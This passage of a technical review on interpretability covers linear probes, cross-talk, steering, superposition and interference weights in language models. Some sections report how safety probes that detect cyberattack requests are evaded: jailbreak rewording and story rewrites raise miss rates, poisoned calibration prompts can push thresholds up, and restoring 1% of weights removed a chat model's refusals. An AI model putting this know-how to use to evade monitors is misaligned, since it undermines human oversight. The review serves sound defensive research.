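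The kind of text matters as much as the amount. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that use activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe averaged over all tokens raised false alarms on 1.05% of ordinary short requests and 11.41% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. If one request in 100,000 were an attack (an invented figure), a million requests would produce about 10,500 false alarms and 9 true ones, even if no harmless request resembled an attack.

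Their results for long inputs show that changing how token scores are combined can reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short attack in a prompt of up to a million tokens, and the linear probe missed 99% of such attacks. Taking the maximum of a running average instead cut the misses to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. A more elaborate probe, trained only on short texts, kept both rates low, with 3.0% missed and 1.2% false alarms. The researchers chose their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also passed uncertain cases to a language model. Sending it about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars.

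A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds at a 1% false-alarm rate, then applied the frozen probes and thresholds to updated versions of the same models. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In the worst, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC in those 10 moved by more than 0.0058. Changes in the mean and spread of the readings on harmless prompts explained most of the increase, as one would expect if an update shifts the background against which the concept is read. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the rate without new labels. The stored prompts need protection, because an attacker who replaced 1% of them with well-chosen harmful prompts could push the threshold so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7%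 of harmful prompts.

### Judging a probe

A researcher should first test the probe on text full of other concepts. Testing a French probe only on French and English news, for example, can't reveal cross-talk from legal contracts or recipes. The test set should include ordinary text in its natural proportions, text that resembles the target, and text that strongly expresses the concepts most likely to cause cross-talk. With a dictionary, a researcher can find these concepts by taking the dot product of the probe with each dictionary direction, and then collect texts that activate the entries with the largest dot products.

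The test set also has to be large. With 100 active concepts and a threshold of 0.5, a test on 1,000 activations without the concept would show no false alarms about half the time, even though the same error rate produces 206 false readings across the whole layer. The false-alarm rate and miss rate should be reported at a stated threshold, separately for each kind of text.

The next step is to score random directions on the same test. They can score well above chance when the two sets of texts differ in many ways. Suppose every French text comes from a cookery site and every English one from a law firm, so that 50 active concepts are common to all the French texts, another 50 are common to all the English ones, and each text has 50 more of its own. Half of all random directions would separate the sets with an AUROC of at least 0.75, if the researcher chooses the sign that gives the higher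 score. A score of 0.8 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects French.

Random directions can also look meaningful to a person. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model. The annotators found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A convincing description of a probe's top-scoring texts is therefore weak evidence that the probe's direction is meaningful.

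The shuffled-label control refits the probe on the same texts with randomly assigned labels. Accuracy on held-out texts should then fall to 50%. If whole documents get random labels and accuracy stays above 50%, the training and test sets probably contain passages from the same documents.

Choosing the best of many detectors also requires an allowance for chance. If 73,728 useless detectors each guess at random on 100 balanced examples, the best will be right about 71 times. The researcher therefore has to choose the detector on one set of texts and score it on another.

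Neither control detects a misleading cue in the training data. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the inputs and the labels, including the cue's, and a random direction has no special relation to the cue. The last step is therefore to read the false alarms and look for what they have in common. If they share only unusually long activations, the likely cause is diffuse cross-talk, and a higher threshold will help. If most of them share one concept, such as being a recipe, the cause is either an overlap in the network or a cue in the training data.

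### Cross-talk or a misleading cue

Suppose the directions for "is in French" and "is a recipe" overlap by only 0.02, and that French has strength 1 and recipe strength 1.5 when present. In the training data, every French text is a recipe and no English text is. The simplest probe for French is the difference between the two groups' average activations, which equals the French direction plus 1.5 times the recipe direction. Scaled to length 1, the probe responds by about 0.55 per unit of French strength and 0.83 per unit of recipe strength. A French recipe scores about 1.8, so the natural threshold is halfway, at 0.9. An English recipe scores about 1.25, which is a false alarm, and French news scores about 0.55, so the probe misses it.

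The true overlap would account for only 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 of the reading on an English recipe, so nearly all of the error comes from the training data. To check this, a researcher needs an estimate of the French direction that doesn't depend on recipes, which can be made from four groups of texts: French recipes, English recipes, French news and English news. Subtracting the average activation of English recipes from that of French recipes cancels the recipe component, and the same subtraction for news cancels the news component. The mean of the two differences estimates the French direction. Subtracting news from recipes within each language gives the recipe direction in the same way. A few hundred texts per group are enough to tell an overlap of 0.02 from one of 0.6. If the overlap is small but the probe responds strongly to recipes, the error comes from the cue in the training data. If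 the overlap is large, even a probe that matched the French direction exactly would respond to recipes.

Refitting the probe on balanced data is a less informative test because it should remove the false alarms in both cases. A probe fitted on English recipes as well as French ones also learns to cancel a real overlap. Refitting should therefore improve the probe even if the cause of the false alarms is unknown.

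A researcher can test for an accidental overlap by fitting a new probe on the same texts in a second network trained from a different seed. If the confusion with recipes disappears, an accidental overlap caused it. If it recurs, the cause may be the texts or a real relationship between the concepts.

### How often probes match their target

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurately probes can classify concepts using misleading cues alone. They used activations from ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 concepts such as horse, car and building. For each concept, they fitted an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then fitted a second probe on the first one's mistakes. For horse, for example, they collected images without horses that the first probe had classified as horses, and fitted the second probe to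 separate those from other images without horses. The second probe's training images contained no horses, but probes fitted this way still classified their concepts correctly 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

The two probes for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for two related concepts, sink and toilet. Most of what an ordinary probe used was therefore also present in images without the concept. This alone doesn't show whether the overlap came from the training images or the network. A probe for "horse" could give a false positive on a cow because both animals stand in pastures, or because the network represents them along overlapping directions.

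The researchers' other results suggest that backgrounds had a large part in it. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 0.83 to 0.55, though some of that drop may come from the artificial look of the edited images. They also split each probe's reading into contributions from different parts of the image, and found that the car probe relied partly on the road and the building probe partly on the upper corners, which are usually sky. Probes fitted to respond only where the object was were less accurate on ordinary images but lost less accuracy on random backgrounds, where they reached 0.61 at best, and no probe matched its concept fully.

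None of the work reviewed here repeats this exact experiment on a language model, but the same problem exists for text. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a model trained on chess games in which probes for castling rights scored 0.89 even on a copy with random weights, because castling rights can be inferred from the move number and the notation.

### Autoencoder entries compared with plain probes

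Comparisons so far mostly favour plain probes over probes built on sparse autoencoders, even though an autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels and so might avoid the cues that mislead a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compared the two kinds of probe in the settings where a ready-made list of concepts should help most: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, the autoencoder probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations in all four settings, though they did better on some individual datasets. Adding them to a combination of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

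Wu and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 for 500 concepts in two sizes of the model Gemma 2. Linear probes, directions computed as a difference of averages, and a method that trains a single direction to alter the model's behaviour detected concepts about equally well, and all three beat autoencoder entries. The autoencoder for the smaller size came from a different version of the model than the one tested, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

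Some evidence does favor autoencoder-based probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites earlier work on a synthetic bioweapons dataset, where these probes sometimes beat the baselines when they combined readings from several tokens. Another group reported an advantage when it probed all the entries after reducing each one to active or inactive.

The plain probe may do better because it learns to cancel cross-talk for a single target, whereas an autoencoder's encoder has to work for thousands of entries. An autoencoder entry can also fail to detect its concept even when its direction is right. In an artificial setting with known concepts, Bal (2026) found that 2 of 22 entries whose directions closely matched a concept stayed inactive whenever that concept was present. In a deliberately damaged dictionary, the number rose to 17.

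Dictionaries can still suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, an advantage that none of these comparisons measured. A researcher can then fit a probe for each suggested concept and test it as above.

### Steering as a check

Another common test is steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model is running and checking whether the output changes as expected. If adding the French direction makes the model write in French, the direction has something to do with French. Steering goes beyond correlation, but it is only a partial check on a reading.

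Adding α times the direction of concept i changes the dot-product reading of concept j by α times their overlap. With α = 10 in the running example, the readings of about 410 other concepts move by more than 0.5, half of them upwards, and the nearest neighbour's moves by about 0.74. A change in the output may come from any of these other concepts. Steering with a badly aligned probe can also produce the expected output. At α = 10, the French probe contaminated by recipes would add 5.5 units of French and 8.3 of recipe. The model might well answer in French, and the researcher might not suspect the probe if the answer was about food.

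A failed steering attempt doesn't refute the reading either, because the best vector for reading a concept is often the wrong one for adding it. For example, the probe that reads "cat" without any error from "happy" is 1.56 times the cat direction minus 0.94 times the happy direction, so steering along it would add cat and remove happiness. A researcher should steer with an estimate of the concept's own direction, such as the one from the four groups of texts. Even then, steering may fail because the later layers don't use the concept, although a probe can read it.

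Large additions also damage the model. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, whichever method was used. On a combined score from 0 to 2 for fluency, instruction following and presence of the concept, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, directions from a difference of averages scored 0.24 and autoencoder entries scored 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen later found that choosing entries better raised the autoencoder's score considerably, though not to the level of prompting.

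Steering one concept can unavoidably affect others. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on models of brain recordings in which researchers tried to suppress signs of disease and signs of age separately, but could not change either without changing the other. A useful steering test therefore reports the effect at several strengths, the effect of a random direction of the same length, and the change in concepts that should have stayed the same.

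### Overlap and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a network fail, and overlap gives an attacker one way to do this. In the running example, an attacker who knows the directions could trigger a false alarm by activating about ten concepts that overlap the target by more than 0.05. Activating concepts that overlap the target negatively would hide it when it is present.

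Researchers have not settled whether this explains the adversarial failures of real networks. Gorton and Lewis argued in 2025 that adversarial examples arise from superposition, and found that toy networks trained to resist attacks had less of it. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi investigated the reason using networks that store 100 artificial concepts in 20 dimensions. Training on attacked inputs made the networks represent fewer concepts, and the dropped ones tended to have the more harmful overlaps. In another experiment, 30 concepts were strong and 70 weak, and the networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak ones.

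The design of that experiment nearly guarantees its result. The attacks could move an input by about 10% of its average length, or roughly 1.3 at one of the sparsity levels tested, while a weak concept never exceeds 0.2. An attack that large can easily erase or imitate a weak concept, so storing one doesn't help the network, regardless of how much it overlaps with other concepts.

According to Shi and colleagues, the best evidence that overlap contributes to adversarial vulnerability comes from an artificial task in which researchers widened the network until every class could have its own orthogonal direction. But widening a network also adds capacity, and nobody has yet shown that reducing overlap at a fixed width improves robustness without hurting performance. Studies that count concepts in different ways also disagree about whether adversarial training increases or decreases the number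 of concepts a network represents.

Deployed probes are vulnerable to rewording in any case. The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 14% of plainly worded attacks, 70% of the same attacks reworded with known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards), and 48% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Their better probes handled the known jailbreaks well. The one they selected missed 2.4% of those, but it still missed 42% of the stories. These failures may be due as much to a lack of such texts in the training data as to overlap, and the experiments don't separate the two causes.

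## Reading connections between concepts off the weights

A reading shows that a concept is present at one layer. To explain how a network gets from its input to its output, a researcher also needs to know how concepts affect one another, for example whether "is in French" makes the word "le" more likely to come next. The weights, the fixed numbers a network learns in training, should show these connections for every input at once. But concepts affect one another through the same few thousand dimensions, so overlap distorts the connections read off the weights as well as the readings.

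### How unrelated concepts become connected

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the activation, and every later layer reads the sum. If an earlier layer writes concept i along the direction w_i and a later component reads with the vector v_j, then one unit of concept i changes that component's input by v_j · w_i. This number is a virtual weight. The network doesn't store it, so researchers compute it by multiplying the matrices that write to the activation by the matrices that read from it.

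Suppose earlier layers write "is in French" along (1, 0), "is a legal contract" along (0.6, 0.8) and "mentions a dog" along (−0.8, 0.6), as in the first example. The last layer scores possible next words, and the network has learned one rule for each concept. French raises the score of "le", contracts raise the score of "herein" and dogs raise the score of "barked". Each word's vector points along the direction of its concept. Taking the dot product of each concept's direction with each word's vector gives nine virtual weights.

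| Concept | "le" | "herein" | "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in French | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Is a legal contract | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions a dog | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Only the three weights of 1 correspond to rules. The others are interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist because concepts share dimensions and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone who trusted them would wrongly conclude that French text makes "herein" more likely and that dogs make French words less likely. The network still works, because a French text at strength 2 gives "le" a score of 2 and "herein" only 1.2.

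In the running example, 300,000 concepts that write and 300,000 that read make 90 billion virtual weights. If the directions are random and each reading vector has length 1 and matches a single concept, 300,000 of these weights reflect real connections, and about 124 million others are larger than 0.05. A real connection of strength 0.05 would therefore be impossible to identify by its size.

The network can also have a weight matrix between the two sets of concepts, and then many connections are stored in the same weights. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) named this weight superposition. If the network stores each connection by adding it to one small matrix, the interference between two connections is the overlap of their sources times the overlap of their targets. Suppose "French" should excite "predict a French word" with weight 1, "French" and "contract" overlap by 0.6,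 and "predict a French word" and "predict legal jargon" overlap by 0.5. Storing the French connection then adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the connection from "contract" to "predict legal jargon".

With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a product of two overlaps is typically only 1/4,096. But 100,000 unrelated connections of strength 1 would together give every pair of concepts a spurious weight of about 0.077, five times the typical overlap between two directions.

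According to the note, weights also seemed able to interfere constructively, unlike concept directions. Suppose a matrix maps each of the 300,000 concepts to itself. A concept's connection to itself then includes its squared overlap with every other concept. These squares are never negative and add up to about 73 for random directions, so they strengthen the connection.

### A toy network with known connections

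Researchers began to suspect that trained language models contain interference weights while working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model. They multiplied out the weights from each entry of a learned dictionary to each possible next token. According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, had weights to senseless tokens that overlapped in size with its weights to plausible ones. When the researchers plotted such weights from two separately trained models against each other, some agreed and others looked unrelated.

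To see whether interference could produce these patterns, Olah and colleagues went back to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of concepts into fewer dimensions and rebuilds it. If W holds the concept directions and b the biases, the output is

$$x' = \max(0,\; W^\top W x + b)$$

The entries of WᵀW are both the overlaps between concepts and the virtual weights from each input concept to each output concept. The correct weights are known, because each concept should connect only to itself. The main network represented 100 concepts, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 are needed and 9,900 should be zero. Those 9,900 can't all be zero, because 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions must overlap by at least 0.2 on average.

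They tested whether a weight was real by setting it to zero and measuring the change in the loss. If the loss rose, the network was using the weight; otherwise, the weight was interference. In a histogram, the weights that passed this test formed a distinct group, much like the weights of a Hebrew entry in the 2023 study.

Olah and colleagues then trained the same network from a second random seed and compared the two sets of weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early because the resulting weights matched the language model better. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly between seeds, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed.

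A threshold on size would be enough to pick out the real connections in this network, so they built a harder one. It had 128 concepts in 16 dimensions, each active 30% of the time, and was trained to compute a random set of connections from inputs to outputs. The concepts fell into eight blocks of 16, and 10% of the possible connections within blocks were nonzero, with strengths spread between 0 and 1. There were no connections between blocks, so about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights were real connections. Many of these were weak, and the real and spurious weights overlapped in size, as they had for base64. The result is fragile, because the resemblance to base64 disappeared when the network was trained to convergence.

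Testing every weight by removing it is accurate but takes a lot of compute, and the running example would need 90 billion tests. Olah and colleagues compared measures that are faster to compute, including the weight's size, how often it has any effect, and its average effect on the concept it feeds. A measure could be useful without finding every real weight. The measures looked much better when judged by how much of the total loss reduction their selected weights accounted for than by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

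Removing weights one at a time also misses the effect of removing many together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn a ranking of components. At each training step they pick a random number of components to keep, partly replace the rest, and adjust every component's score to reduce the loss. The method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. The researchers also ranked the weight changes that turned a base model into the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values stopped the chat model from refusing requests while preserving its capabilities. Olah and colleagues suggest using training in a similar way to choose which virtual weights to keep, with a small penalty on keeping them.

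### The same test in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP, the block that contains all its neurons, with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a block's output from its input using a few active entries. The model was small enough that they could multiply out every path between tokens, positions, transcoder entries, attention and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times as many as the parameters that produce them.

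The word ACETYLCHOLINE illustrates the problem. The model completes it by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight can only worsen the predictions. The connection runs directly from one token to another, so a badly learned dictionary cannot explain it. With 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions, the network cannot set each of these connections independently.

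Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

For a weight w that runs from a source of strength s to the score of one possible next token, and a model that gives that token probability p, the effectiveness is

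$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2 \;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where the average is over the training text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. Suppose the source has strength 1. A weight of 3 to a token with probability one in a million scores 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 10% scores 0.045, which is 10,000 times as much. A large weight can therefore be almost irrelevant if other paths through the network keep its target improbable.

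The helpfulness of the same weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,h\big]$$

where h is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. For a weight of 1 and a probability of 10%, the logarithm is −0.065. If the token really comes next 10% of the time, the helpfulness is −0.065 + 0.1 = 0.035. If it never comes next, the helpfulness is −0.065. The effectiveness is 0.045 in both cases, so it can't show whether a weight does good or harm. For "utions", h is always 0 and the logarithm is always negative, so the weight does harm every time "IN" occurs, though very little each time.

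Computing effectiveness for all 331 million weights took one pass through 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is much harder to measure because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and the average is close to zero. Turner and colleagues estimated it over a billion tokens, but only for 7,765 randomly chosen weights and the ones in their worked examples.

### Why size is a poor guide

For the token "IN", sorting by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list, because its weight was only about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights. "T" and "E" ranked first and second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations. Weight size was a poor guide to effectiveness. Half the weights from "IN" were at least about a third as large as the largest one, but half had less than a ten-thousandth of the highest effectiveness.

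The largest weights are sometimes very helpful, as in a transcoder entry for Chinese text, where they went to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop. But an entry for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but helpful and harmful weights were still mixed together through most of the upper range.

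Large weights can also cancel one another. One entry responds to newlines inside blocks of code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position reaches the entry both directly and through attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier tokens, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weights that affected the entry most turned out to be negative ones from spaces. Both spaces and newlines receive a signal through attention that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the entry from responding to spaces. A researcher who looked only at the largest weights would have mistaken the entry for a position detector.

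In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the whole model, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect this, because training reduces the largest errors and does little about connections that barely affect the output.

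### Removing the weights that do little

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Their model had a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for a model that guesses uniformly.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
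| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | under 0.1 |

Removing 70% of the weights lost about 0.2% of what the model gained from training. Pruning by size did much worse at almost every sparsity level. But keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, raised the loss sharply.

Even the pruned model has far too many connections for a person to read, and better scoring would not help much. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Keeping only the most helpful 2.4% would preserve 90% of the total, but that still leaves about 8 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. This estimate also assumes that removing many weights together has the same effect as removing each one alone.

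Interference cannot be the only reason there are so many virtual weights, since so many of them are helpful. Turner and colleagues suspect that the list of concepts is also a cause. Suppose 2,000 tokens can end a word and 2,000 can begin one. The rule that a new word follows a finished one then takes 4 million helpful virtual weights between tokens, but only one connection if "ends a word" and "begins a word" are concepts. They conclude that removing interference will probably not produce a readable model unless researchers also find a better set of concepts.

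Other researchers avoid the expansion by training models whose weights are mostly zero. Turner and colleagues cite a replication of that work in which the small circuits looked readable but could misrepresent what the model computed.

### One prompt at a time

Interference weights are a problem for anyone who wants a description that holds for all inputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, mostly avoided them by describing one input at a time. They trained transcoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's nodes are the tokens, the active transcoder entries and the likely outputs. The connection from one node to another is

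$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the strength of the source on this prompt and w is the weight between them, including paths through attention. An inactive source contributes zero, and inactive targets don't appear in the graph at all. With about 100 active entries per token out of as many as 30 million, almost all the virtual weights drop out. Further pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

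To make the connections linear, the researchers hold fixed how much each token attends to the others, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. It also leaves out concepts that matter because something suppressed them. The graph still includes interference between concepts that are both active, as it should, because that interference affects the output on this prompt. A graph for one French contract may not apply to the next one.

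To get from single prompts back to general connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two ends are active together. Their preferred version, the target-weighted expected residual attribution, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

where V_ij is the virtual weight from entry i to entry j, and a_i and a_j are their strengths. The fraction is the average strength of the source when the target is active, with more weight on text where the target is strong. Effective interference, the measure that Costa and Tolooshams defined for pairs of dictionary entries, combines overlap with use in a similar way. The table gives four invented connections to the concept "predict a French word".

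| Source | Virtual weight | Average strength when target is active | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in French | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Mentions a dog | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Is running text | 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Is in German | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The weighting correctly removes the dog connection, which has the largest positive virtual weight. But it promotes the tiny connection from "is running text", because that concept is strong in nearly every document, and it removes the connection from German. If German text suppresses French words so well that the two are never active together, the formula treats them as unconnected. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

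They tried the method on an entry in the 18-layer model that makes the model say the name of a game. Its largest raw virtual weights included many unrelated concepts, and the weighted list was much easier to interpret. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used a simpler filter, keeping only the entries that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, entries for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

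Ameisen and colleagues also checked how many virtual weights are ever used. They sampled 1,000 entries and counted how often pairs were active together over about 150 million tokens. (Turner and colleagues later attributed this evidence to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but *Circuit Tracing* reports it for the 18-layer model.) Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a substantial share joined entries that were never active together. The researchers call this suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample could have missed rare uses. Their largest transcoder for that model has 10 million entries, with about 88 active per token, so two unrelated entries of average frequency would be active together about once in 13 billion tokens. A sample of 150 million tokens therefore can't distinguish a connection that the model never uses from one that it uses rarely.

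### Whether interference weights can be ignored

Olah and colleagues think researchers who study a model's alignment, or whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intended, can probably ignore interference weights. These weights don't reflect anything that training favoured, and they make the loss worse or leave it unchanged. The one-layer model gives this view some support, since the total harm in the random sample of weights was only about 8% of the total help. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced, though, and call for serious scrutiny of the claim. They suggest that the ability to analyse a whole model through its weights may depend on it.

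Their main doubt is about adversarial inputs. Interference weights are real connections, and some researchers suspect that they cause adversarial examples. The measures above can't settle this because they average over training text. For example, a virtual weight of 0.5 between two concepts that never occur together in that text has a co-activation weighting of zero, but it adds 5 to the target's input on a prompt written to activate the source at strength 10. Ignoring the weight would be reasonable when explaining ordinary behaviour, but it would be a mistake when predicting what an attacker could do.

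Some evidence suggests that structure that looks accidental isn't always noise. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that dictionary entries with several apparently unrelated meanings recur across model architectures and training methods, and that these associations systematically affect behaviour. If so, some connections that look senseless to a person would pass the two-seed test as real. The finding is about concepts rather than virtual weights, so it doesn't show that interference weights recur. But it is a reason not to call a connection interference just because nobody can explain it, and the loss test doesn't depend on such an explanation.

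Finally, nobody can delete an interference weight from the network itself. The one-layer model's 331 million virtual weights are products of 2.9 million parameters, so changing a parameter to remove "utions" would also change many other connections. The pruning experiments removed weights from an expanded copy, and the original network still contains those weights. Finding no dangerous connection in the pruned copy therefore doesn't show that the original has none.
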